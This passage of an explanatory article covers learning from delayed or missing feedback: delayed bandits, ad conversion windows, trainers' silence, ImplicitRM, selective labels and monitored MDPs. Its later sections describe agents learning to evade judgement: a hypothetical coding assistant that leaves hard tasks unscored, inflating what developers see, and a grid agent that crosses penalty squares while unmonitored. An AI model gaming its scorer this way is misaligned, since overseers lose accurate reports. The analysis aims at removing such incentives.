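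The extra waiting comes from the design of their algorithm. It chooses in advance which decisions to learn from, so that the speed of the replies can't influence the selection. It then waits until nearly all the replies about those decisions are in. To estimate rewards to within 0.1 with 100 features, it waits for 99% of them. Finally, it calculates the best and worst cases for the missing replies separately for each option, because the same missing reply could raise the estimate for one option and lower it for another.

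No algorithm can do much better. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove this with a large set of options that have almost nothing in common, one of which is much better than the rest. Feedback on any other option then gives very little information about which one is best. If the few replies that carry this information arrive very late, the early replies are useless, and the learner can find the best option only by happening to try it. The average delay can still be modest. With 100 features, roughly a tenth of the replies could carry the information. If these take 10,000 rounds and the rest arrive immediately, the average delay is only 1,000 rounds.

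### When the delay is itself the judgement

Sometimes the goal is to shorten or lengthen the delay itself. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. When a learner chooses routes for data through a network, a shorter delay is better because the data arrives sooner. When it chooses website content to hold visitors' attention, the delay is the time they stay, so a longer one is better.

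In such cases, the learner gains information by waiting, because a message that hasn't arrived after 80 steps must carry a loss at least as large as the one that corresponds to an 80-step delay. The extra regret can therefore be much smaller than with reward-dependent delays in general, where it can be on the order of the longest possible delay.

How much smaller the extra regret is depends on whether the learner is trying to minimise the delay or maximise it. Suppose the learner wants the faster of two routes, one taking 10 steps and the other 1,000. The first messages arrive by the fast route after 10 steps, and the learner can then begin to prefer it. The extra regret is of the order of the shortest average delay. Now suppose the learner wants the article that holds readers longer, and one holds them for 500 seconds and the other for 1,000. The learner cannot tell the two apart until the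 readers of the first article leave, so the extra regret is of the order of the second-longest average delay.

Schlisselberg and colleagues built a learner for each case. Both keep a threshold for how good the best arm must be, drop any arm that is clearly worse, and relax the threshold if no arm is left. In simulations with 30 arms, 150,000 steps and delays of up to 5,000 steps, both learners had lower regret than OPSE.

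This advantage disappears in linear bandits. Schlisselberg and colleagues later proved that the extra regret can be on the order of the longest possible delay, even if the best option has no delay. An ordinary bandit learner can treat a long wait for feedback on a route as evidence that the route is slow. But a linear learner may have to judge a route by trying others with similar features, and a long wait for feedback on those doesn't prove that the route itself is slow.

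## What goes wrong when silence is read as an answer?

A learner that compares network routes can treat a long wait as evidence of a slow route, because every message eventually arrives. But people may never reply, and many systems follow a fixed rule that records silence as either a "no" or approval. Either rule fills the gaps in the data, so a made-up answer looks the same as a real one.

In the assistant example, a learner that counts silence as approval picks style B, the worse style, as BHO would. A learner that counts silence as rejection estimates that style A satisfies 7% of users and style B 6%, so it picks A. That choice is correct only because satisfied users of both styles reply equally often. If 12% of style B's satisfied users replied instead of 10%, B would get 72 positive replies per 1,000 conversations against A's 70, and the learner would pick B.

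### Clicks and late purchases

Online advertisers want to know how many people who click on an advertisement go on to buy something. A shop can report a purchase, but as Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018) point out in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, customers send no message when they decide not to buy. The advertiser therefore can't distinguish a customer who will buy tomorrow from one who never will. In a public data set from the advertising company Criteo, only about 60% of purchases came within a day of the click, and the slowest took 30 days.

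Advertising systems commonly wait for a fixed time and then record every click without a purchase as a "no". Some of these customers will still buy later, and *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (2022) calls their clicks fake negatives. Waiting longer produces fewer fake negatives, but the system then learns from older data, which is a drawback when products and customers change quickly.

The window can also reverse the order of two advertisements. Expensive products typically take customers longer to decide on, according to Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*. Suppose one advertisement is for a sofa and the other for a lamp:

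| | Sofa | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| People who buy after clicking | 20% | 15% |
| Share of purchases that come within the window | 40% | 80% |
| Recorded purchase rate | 8% | 12% |

The system ranks the lamp above the sofa, although the sofa sells better, and loses five purchases per hundred clicks for as long as it runs. At these purchase rates, the ranking is wrong whenever the share of lamp purchases made within the window is more than a third larger than the share of sofa purchases made within it.

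Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, replaced the fixed window with a model in two parts. One part predicts whether a customer will ever buy, and the other predicts how long a buyer will take. Let p be the chance that the customer ever buys, and suppose that buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ days. The likelihood of a purchase after exactly d days is then

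p × λe^(−λd),

and the probability of no purchase within t days is

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λt).

In the second formula, the first term covers people who will never buy, and the second term covers people who will buy but have not done so yet. Training adjusts p and λ to make the recorded purchases and silences as likely as possible. Both parameters can vary with the customer and the advertisement.

If a customer has been silent for t days, the probability that they will still buy is p × e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λt)), where p is the share of customers who eventually buy and 1/λ is their average delay in days. The formula for pending side effects in cancer trials has the same form. If 20% of customers eventually buy and the average delay is five days, this probability is 17% after one silent day, 3% after ten and less than 0.1% after thirty. The model therefore treats an old silence almost as a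 "no" and learns very little from a recent one.

*Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) builds a similar model into a bandit learner that uses Thompson sampling and treats the eventual purchase and the delay as hidden quantities. The program estimates how many silent customers will still buy, uses the result to improve its estimates of the purchase rate and the delays, and repeats both steps.

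These corrections are only as accurate as their model of the delays. *Display advertising* (2017) reports that delays can last from milliseconds to months. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) add that the pattern of delays differs between advertisers, often fits no standard curve and can change over time.

A new advertisement is especially hard to judge because a low purchase rate and a long delay before purchase look alike at first. If 20% of the people who click eventually buy, with an average delay of five days, about 3.6% have bought after one day. The figure is the same if 40% eventually buy, with an average delay of ten and a half days. The two cases become easy to tell apart only later. After ten days, 17% have bought in the first case and 25% in the second.

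### When a waiting window keeps the right order

A system can rank advertisements correctly without knowing the delays if the delays follow the same distribution for every advertisement. If a share τ of all purchases comes within the window, the recorded purchase rate is τ times the true rate. With τ = 40% for both products, the sofa's true rate of 20% is recorded as 8% and the lamp's 15% as 6%. Both recorded rates are far too low, but the sofa still ranks above the lamp.

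Vernade and colleagues use this in a linear bandit learner, OTFLinUCB, which ignores purchases that arrive after the window closes. It estimates the feature weights multiplied by τ, without needing the value of τ. Even when all advertisements share the same delay distribution, a new advertisement has more recent clicks, so fewer of its purchases have been recorded. OTFLinUCB accounts for this by adding a term to its bonus for each decision whose window is still open.

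The lost purchases still slow the learner down. If 40% of purchases come within the window (τ = 0.4), the main term of its regret bound is 2.5 times as large as it would be if they all did. Vernade and colleagues suspect that this bound is looser than necessary, but they prove that the worst-case regret must grow by a factor of about √(1/τ), or 1.6 here. Lengthening the window raises τ but also increases a second term in the bound. They suggest a window of twice the average delay, which is always long enough for at least half of the purchases.

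Manegueu and colleagues drop the assumption that all arms share one delay distribution but, like Vernade and colleagues, assume that the delay is unrelated to whether the customer buys. If customers who decided against buying also reported their decision, the reports received so far would be a fair sample for each arm. The bias comes entirely from recording the silence of non-buyers and slow buyers in the same way.

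Without any limit on the delays, the problem has no solution, because an arm that always succeeds but whose successes never arrive produces the same data as an arm that always fails. Manegueu and colleagues therefore assume that, on every arm, at most a fraction m^(−b) of the delays are longer than m rounds. If b = 0.3, up to 50% of delays may exceed 10 rounds, 25% may exceed 100, and 6% may exceed 10,000.

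The PatientBandits algorithm divides an arm's successes so far by the number of times it has used that arm. It treats silence as failure until a success arrives, with no time limit, so late successes still count. It then adds the usual UCB bonus and a second bonus of 2/n^b, where n is the number of uses and b is capped at ½. With b = 0.3, the second bonus is still about 0.13 after 10,000 uses. The algorithm therefore tries an arm whose successes may arrive slowly more often than the arm's record seems to justify.

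On any fixed problem, PatientBandits' regret eventually grows no faster than log T, as it would without delays. But when b is below ½, the worst-case regret grows as T^(1−b) instead of √T, and no learner can avoid this. The designer also has to supply b. Manegueu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a learner with the best guarantee for long delays can't also have the best guarantee when the delays turn out to be shorter.

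A simulation with two arms compared PatientBandits with D-UCB, an older algorithm that assumes both arms have the same delays, using windows of 10, 50, 100 and 200 rounds. The arms had success rates of 60% and 80%, and the better arm had much longer delays (b = 0.3, against 1 for the other). D-UCB's regret grew linearly, while PatientBandits found the better arm.

Manegueu and colleagues attribute this to bias, which is clearly right for the short windows. With a window of 10 rounds, the better arm's recorded success rate is about 40% and the other arm's is 54%. But with a window of 200 rounds, the better arm's rate is 64% and the other's is 60%, so D-UCB should have found the better arm in a long enough run.

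### What a trainer's silence means

For an advertiser, permanent silence means that the customer didn't buy. But when a person trains a program, the meaning of silence depends on how the trainer gives feedback. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only punishes means the dog did well.

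Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built this into a learner. In their model, the trainer first decides whether a move was right, and is mistaken with a small probability ε. A trainer who thinks the move was right stays silent with probability s₁ and otherwise rewards it. One who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability s₀ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is therefore

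(1 − ε)s₁ + εs₀ after a right move, and

εs₁ + (1 − ε)s₀ after a wrong one.

A trainer who ignores 10% of the moves that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong, and who misjudges 5% of all moves, will be silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that the move was wrong by about six. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, one silence raises the probability that the move was wrong from 50% to 86%. If the trainer ignores right and wrong moves equally often, silence carries no information and the learner should disregard it.

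Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs to be told the trainer's habits. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. Explicit rewards and punishments show which moves are right in some situations, and the program checks how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves there. It then applies what it has learned to the remaining situations. For each possible move in a situation, it calculates

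w × (rewards − punishments) + v × silences,

and picks the move with the highest total. The weight w is positive, while v is negative if the trainer is mostly silent after mistakes and positive if the trainer is mostly silent after correct moves.

In their experiments, people trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards the correct side. After each run, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In the first two studies, trainers fell into these groups, depending on whether they responded to right and wrong moves more than half of the time:

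| Trainer's habit | Training sessions |
|---|---|
| Responded to both right and wrong moves | 93 |
| Responded mainly to right moves | 125 |
| Responded mainly to wrong moves | 6 |
| Seldom responded to either | 3 |

These proportions vary between groups of trainers. Loftin and colleagues recruited some participants from dog-training communities, and those with dog-training experience were more likely to respond mainly to right moves. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who trained the same dog, 85% of sessions included responses to both right and wrong moves. A learner that assumed one fixed meaning for silence would therefore suit some groups of trainers better than others.

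The second study compared I-SABL with a version of SABL that ignores silence. The dog learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with SABL. The conditions favoured I-SABL, since in three-quarters of the sessions the trainers began by responding mainly to correct moves. The study counted only sessions that the trainer had declared finished, and only 26 of the 43 participants finished one. If people gave up on dogs that weren't learning, the results make both algorithms look better than they were.

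A simulation shows how much damage a wrong interpretation can do. The learner had to work out which of 192 possible tasks a simulated trainer had in mind on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The trainer ignored 10% of one kind of move and 90% of the other. These are the average numbers of steps before the learner identified the task:

| How the learner treated silence | Trainer who mostly rewards | Trainer who mostly punishes |
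|---|---|---|
| Knew its meaning from the start | 65 | 51 |
| Inferred its meaning (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| Disregarded it | 153 | 191 |
| Assumed the opposite meaning | failed in most runs | failed in most runs |

Disregarding silence cost the learner time, but assuming the opposite meaning usually prevented it from learning the task at all.

The model assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, but real trainers may change theirs. One participant began by rewarding every correct move, then rewarded only some of them once the dog had improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. This person's silence was at first a sign of a mistake, but later it was much weaker evidence of one. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right that people stop praising what a program does reliably, such changes are common. With the habits in the earlier calculation, five silences outweigh three rewards, so a learner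 that kept interpreting silence the same way could abandon a move it had already learned. I-SABL keeps revising its estimate of the trainer's habits, which gives it some protection, but it fits a single pair of habits to the whole session.

I-SABL can infer what silence means because each move in this task is either always right or always wrong, and explicit feedback eventually shows which. But one user may like an assistant's answer and another may not, so even many replies from other users don't reveal what a particular silent user thought.

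### Learning from what people copy

Users rarely rate a chatbot's answers, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, so developers have looked for signals that people give without being asked, such as copying an answer. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or simply had no use for a copy. The data then contain some positives and many unlabelled cases. Statisticians call learning from such data positive-unlabelled learning.

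Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for this problem and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The method trains a reward model and assigns every case to one of four groups:

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to give feedback | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
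| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

A copied answer always belongs to the first group. For the others, the program estimates the probability of each remaining group with two neural networks. One is the reward model, which predicts the chance p that a user likes the answer, and the other predicts the chance q that the user is inclined to give feedback. The share of answers that users copy should then be p × q. If a user didn't copy the answer, the probability that they nevertheless liked it is

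r = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The reward model's training objective uses these probabilities as partial labels. Where an ordinary objective would count each uncopied answer as fully disliked, ImplicitRM counts it as liked with weight r and disliked with weight 1 − r:

loss for a copied answer = −log p

loss for an uncopied answer = −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p).

The program calculates r from its current predictions, holds it fixed while it adjusts both networks, and then calculates it again.

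Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the collections of rated answers that the tests of *CausalRM* also used. They turned the ratings into "liked" and "disliked" and simulated which answers people would copy. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average every time:

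| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as rejection | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for uneven reply rates, scored only 0.148 on UltraFeedback, because Wang and colleagues had to count uncopied answers as rejections to use it. Older methods that allow for people liking an answer without copying it achieved most of ImplicitRM's improvement over the simple rule. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when copying was rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than the simple rule's when people copied a tenth of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 higher when they copied nine-tenths.

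The researchers also used the reward models to train language models. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, a seven-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 84% of the time when its reward model had been trained with silence counted as rejection, and 93% when it had been trained with ImplicitRM. The best of the other methods reached 91%.

A large part of ImplicitRM's gain may not come from the method itself. Wang and colleagues tested a version without the "positive and passive" group. Every uncopied answer then counts as disliked, so the reward model has the same objective as under the simple rule. Yet this version scored 0.446 on UltraFeedback, while the simple rule scored 0.146. The two must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how carefully the researchers tuned the training.

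### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew what every user thought. The proof assumes that the program has the correct probabilities for the four groups. But copying reveals only the product p × q, and many pairs of values give the same product:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
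|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a user who likes it copies it | 25% | 50% |
| Users who copy it | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the other users who liked it | 75% | 25% |

The training procedure cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If it starts from the first, it counts as satisfied the 20% who copied and 75% of the other 80%, for a total of 80%, which matches its starting value. If it starts from the second, it counts the same 20% and a quarter of the other 80%, for a total of 40%, which again matches. The same happens with any pair of values whose product is 0.2. The theorem is correct, but it assumes information that the data don't contain.

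Satisfaction can't be determined from the copying rate alone. A circumstance that affects copying but not satisfaction would help, as the size of the rating buttons did in the example of Heckman's method. ImplicitRM doesn't require such a circumstance, and both of its networks use the same text, so which of the possible solutions it reaches may depend on the networks' design and starting values.

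The proof also assumes that, for a given question and answer, a user's inclination to give feedback is unrelated to whether they like the answer. The simulation appears to break this assumption, because Wang and colleagues made users active every time they liked an answer but only half the time when they disliked it. They then hid or restored copies at random until users copied the intended share of the answers they liked.

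The difference in activity between satisfied and dissatisfied users is harmless in the simulation, because nobody copies an answer they dislike. The data are the same whether a dissatisfied user is active or passive, so the developers would see the same copies if both groups were equally active.

A more serious limitation of the simulation is that simulated users copy every answer they like with the same probability, whatever the question. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM because real users often copy factual answers but seldom copy a reply in casual conversation, even one they enjoy. The tests therefore leave out the difference that the method is meant to correct.

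Uniform copying also makes the simple rule look worse than it would be in practice. If people copy half of the answers they like, a model that counts silence as rejection predicts 40% approval for an answer that 80% of people like, and 20% for one that 40% like. These low predictions lower R² a lot, but they still rank the answers correctly, as they do for advertisements with a common delay distribution. A developer who only needs to know which answer is better could use the copying rates as they are.

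Copying rates can rank responses wrongly when users copy some kinds of responses they like more often than others. Suppose that 80% of users like a clear explanation and a quarter of those copy it, while 60% like a piece of code and half of those copy it. The copying rates are 20% and 30%, so the code ranks higher even though fewer users like it. Dividing both rates by a single copying probability would not change their order. To correct the error, ImplicitRM would have to estimate from the copies alone that users are half as likely to copy an explanation they like as code they like.

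## Can the learner's own actions decide whether it is judged?

A chatbot's users decide whether to copy an answer, but sometimes the learner's own decision determines whether it gets feedback. A bank that grants a loan later finds out whether the borrower repaid. If it refuses the loan, it never finds out what the applicant would have done. (A trainer who comments less as a program improves is a milder case.)

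### Loans that the bank never made

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome the learner wants to predict. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) adds the example of hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds instances in medical testing, child welfare, policing and social media moderation. The feedback is one-sided because only one of the two possible decisions produces any.

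Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $10 and a default costs it $40, so lending pays if more than 80% of borrowers repay. In one group of applicants, 90% would repay. The bank makes five trial loans to this group, and two or more borrowers default, which happens about 8% of the time. The recorded repayment rate is now 60% or less. If the bank stops lending to the group, it gets no new repayment data to correct that rate, and it gives up an average of $5 on each applicant it turns away.

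The bank can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a group. If only 60% of a group would repay, there is still about an 8% chance that all five trial borrowers repay. The bank then keeps lending, soon sees the defaults, and can correct its estimate.

To discover a wrong refusal, the bank must make some loans that look unprofitable. It could lend to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. After two defaults in five loans, about ten more loans to the good group would on average bring the recorded repayment rate back above 80%, so the bank would notice its mistake after about 200 applicants. In the bad group, the same policy costs 50 cents per applicant for as long as it continues. The bank can reduce this cost by exploring less often as its evidence grows, as UCB does.

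*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) contains a small example of a model that never explores. The model accepts only cases in which a certain feature is 1, whatever positive weight it gives that feature. All of these cases turn out well, so if the model is trained only on accepted cases, its training data include no bad outcomes and no outcomes from the cases it rejects.

If the bank bases its decisions entirely on recorded facts, the missing outcomes are missing at random (MAR). Weighting still can't correct the bias, because refused applicants have a response propensity of zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise note that standard corrections often fail here even if every relevant fact is recorded. They propose adding data based on human experts' decisions where the experts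 are consistent. That helps only if the experts are right, since a prejudice they all share would look like consistency.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses another source of evidence, the differences between decision-makers' rules, such as those of a bank's loan officers. If applicants are assigned to officers at random, the assignment affects whether the bank sees an applicant's outcome but is unrelated to the applicant's creditworthiness, like the size of the rating buttons in the Heckman example. A lenient officer's loans then show how some of a strict officer's rejected applicants would have fared, but the bank still learns nothing about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

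### Paying to see the reward

A bank gets feedback just by making a loan. Other learners have to take an extra step to be judged, such as asking a person or switching on a sensor.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the program, called the agent, is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and action. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add a second process, the monitor. The environment produces a reward after every action, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and its rewards are often negative because monitoring costs something. The agent should maximise

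Σ γ^(t−1) × (environment reward + monitor reward),

where the sum runs over the steps t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Unseen environment rewards count in full. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the floor is still wet.

In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and sees its reward only if it asks. A round trip between A and B gives +2 in one direction and −10 in the other, a total of −8. A round trip between B and C gives +1 and −1, a total of 0. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero can ask when the reward is +2 and not ask when it is −10. It then appears to earn 2 on every round trip between A and B, so it chooses the worse route.

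Parisi and colleagues compared ways of handling unseen rewards on a grid of three by three squares. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 10 for stepping on a penalty square. Each monitored step cost 0.2. In one version the agent could ask for monitoring at any step, and in another it had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. The best policy was to reach the goal safely with as little monitoring as possible. These are the policies the agents had learned after 10,000 steps, with the same result in all 100 runs:

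| Unseen rewards | Agent asks for monitoring | Agent uses a button |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | Crosses penalty squares unmonitored, then asks at the goal | Turns monitoring on and crosses penalty squares |
| Dropped | Asks at every step | Reaches the goal if monitoring is on, moves at random if it is off |
| Predicted | Best policy | Best policy |

The agent that dropped unseen rewards never updated its estimates for unmonitored steps, so it learned how to act only when monitoring was on. The agent that predicted unseen rewards kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each square. It used that average whether monitoring was on or off, so it avoided penalty squares even when the penalty would not have been recorded. It learned more slowly than an agent that saw every reward, taking up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy.

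Parisi and colleagues prove that this kind of prediction leads to the best policy in a finite problem if the agent can keep reaching every state, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. When rewards vary by chance, the proof needs another condition that they don't list, because their monitor may hide a reward based on its value. Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 equally often, and the monitor shows every +1 but only a third of the −1s. All the listed conditions hold, but the visible rewards average 0.5 instead of 0. This problem didn't arise in their experiments because what determined whether the agent saw a reward was whether monitoring was on, not the reward itself.

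### Why hoping for the best can fail

The agent needs data to make predictions, so it must sometimes give up reward to be monitored. Optimistic rules like UCB use observed rewards to correct estimates that are too high, but this correction doesn't work if the agent can try an action without seeing its reward.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are very valuable. Going left without pressing the button then looks best, because the left coin is closer and pressing the button only adds a penalty. The agent takes the small coin, sees no reward and has no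 reason to revise its estimate, so it goes left every time. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pressing the button at least once.

Their alternative separates exploring from earning rewards:

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, with monitoring on and off as separate states. The combination it has tried least becomes its target.
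2. It divides log t, where t is the number of steps so far, by the number of times it has tried the target. If the result exceeds a threshold that the designer sets, it heads for the target. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
3. To find its way, it uses separate estimates of how quickly each action leads to the target. It learns these from its own movements, which it can always see.

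With a threshold of 1, the agent at step 10,000 goes back to anything it has tried nine times or fewer. By step 1,000,000 the cutoff is 13, so the agent keeps exploring, but for a shrinking share of the time. In the corridor, it eventually presses the button and visits both coins while monitoring is on, however unattractive that looks.

The researchers tested this in several small worlds where the large coin was worth 1 and distracting small coins 0.1. Depending on the version, the agent could ask for its reward, press a button, find whichever of several experts was available, or carry out a sequence of penalized actions to unlock monitoring. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs in every setting. Optimism worked very well when every reward was visible and nothing happened by chance, but it often failed even when the monitor only hid half of the non-zero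 rewards at random. The drawback of exploring everything evenly is that the agent spends as much effort on actions whose rewards it already knows as on those whose rewards it has never seen.

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

If some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because a house has no sensor in one room, exploration cannot guarantee the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker goal called minimax optimality. The agent chooses the policy that does best under the worst set of rewards that fits what it can observe. In practice, it treats every reward it can never see as the lowest possible one.

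In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. The minimax policy is to assume the worst about the left path and go up, even if the treasure is really there. Han's BHO instead assumes the best about missing rewards.

Assuming the worst too soon would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode, an episode being one complete attempt at the task. In some it looks for rewards it has never seen, and in others it acts on what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it takes the chance of seeing it on the next attempt to be at most

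1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, this limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in a reward that never appears.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent falls noticeably short of the minimax policy on only a limited number of steps. This limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If monitoring reveals a reward 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. They also show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

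In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 while avoiding a snake and several squares whose reward of −10 was never shown. The new algorithm learned to avoid those squares, even when monitoring revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier exploration method kept visiting them, partly because it started from random guesses about rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually learn the minimax policy if it started from pessimistic guesses. The test also suited a cautious agent because the hidden rewards were the worst possible, and the same caution would have kept the agent away from those squares if their rewards had been good.

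The new algorithm did better than the earlier method in 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about as well in the other five. In the test with 5% visibility, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax policy.

### Predicting rewards for unfamiliar situations

All these methods keep a separate record for each state, which is impossible in large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table of average rewards with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. Their agent waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid, a simple task that still has more than 10²¹ states. It earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor.

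When the agent could see its reward for a penalty of 0.2, the three ways of treating unseen rewards had much the same effects as on the small grid. If unseen rewards were counted as zero, the agent asked for monitoring all the time. If they were dropped, it asked whenever it watered a plant. If they were predicted, it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible result.

The researchers then monitored only the left half of the room. The agent watered plants properly in both halves, although it never saw a reward in the right half. A table could not have done this, since it would have had no entries for the right half. The agent succeeded because plants in both halves had the same needs. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus lowered the reward by 1. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, because it had seen no evidence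 that their different appearance mattered.

To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the monitored half, each from a different random start. Models that make similar predictions for familiar plants may make different ones for unfamiliar plants. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew ten of the models and planned as if the one that predicted the worst result were correct. The agent with a single reward model watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about 4.0 times per episode, although this varied a lot between runs. The most cautious agent watered that kind 0.75 times per episode, and it still watered familiar plants.

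Most of that reduction did not require pessimism. In an earlier version of the study, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) report that an agent that planned for the average of the ten models watered the unfamiliar plant 1.2 times. Pessimism lowered this to 0.75, but it also reduced how often the agent watered familiar plants in the unmonitored half, from about 5.5 times per episode to 4.8. They also found that after about 6 million training steps, the agent that could request monitoring began to perform worse and to request it again.

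### When going unjudged pays

The agents on the grids could ask to be judged, but a learner can also drift into avoiding judgement. Suppose a coding assistant gets +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Half of its tasks are easy, and it succeeds at 80% of them, for an average score of 0.6. It succeeds at only 30% of the hard ones, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. On a tenth of the hard tasks, its output happens to be unreadable to the scoring program, so the attempt goes unjudged. Suppose the user is served equally well whether or not the program can read the output, so the true average is −0.4 for both judged and unjudged attempts.

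Many language models learn by a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one. If a share u of the hard tasks goes unjudged, the average push towards leaving them unjudged is proportional to

u × (1 − u) × (score if unjudged − score if judged).

When unjudged attempts count as zero, the push is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0 + 0.4) = 0.036. It is positive, so the assistant leaves more and more hard tasks unjudged. In the simplest version of the method, dropping the unjudged attempts has the same effect, because an attempt that scores zero changes nothing, just like an attempt that is never used. Judged attempts at hard tasks mostly fail, so they become less likely. Unjudged attempts then become more likely, even though nobody rewarded them, because the probabilities must add up to one.

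If the program instead predicts −0.4 for an unjudged attempt, the push is zero. Once the assistant leaves all its hard tasks unjudged, the choice of rule also changes the average that its developers see. The true average is 0.1 throughout:

| Unjudged attempts | Does going unjudged pay on hard tasks? | Average that developers see |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Dropped | Yes, in the simplest method | 0.6 |
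| Predicted at −0.4 | No | 0.1 |
| Count as −1 | No | −0.2 |

Dropping unjudged attempts doesn't always favor evasion. Practical versions of the method often subtract an average score before each update. If that average covers only judged hard tasks, the judged attempts no longer push the assistant toward or away from evasion. If it also includes easy tasks, hard tasks still score below average, and the updates still favor evasion. A program that estimates a value for each action, as the agents on the grids did, leaves a dropped action at its starting value. It would favor the unjudged action if that value were 0, but not if it were −1.

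Counting every unjudged attempt as −1 removes the incentive to hide, but it also punishes good work that nobody judged. An assistant trained this way might learn to avoid tasks on which users seldom comment. Predicting the missing scores has a different weakness, because when all the hard tasks go unjudged, the program gets no new evidence about them. If it starts to predict their scores from easy tasks, it will give unjudged attempts about +0.6, which rewards hiding even more than a score of zero does.

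### Cursor's experience with live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described such effects in products that it trains on users' responses. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains the model by a policy gradient method, with a new version and fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, showing it earns on average

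0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%.

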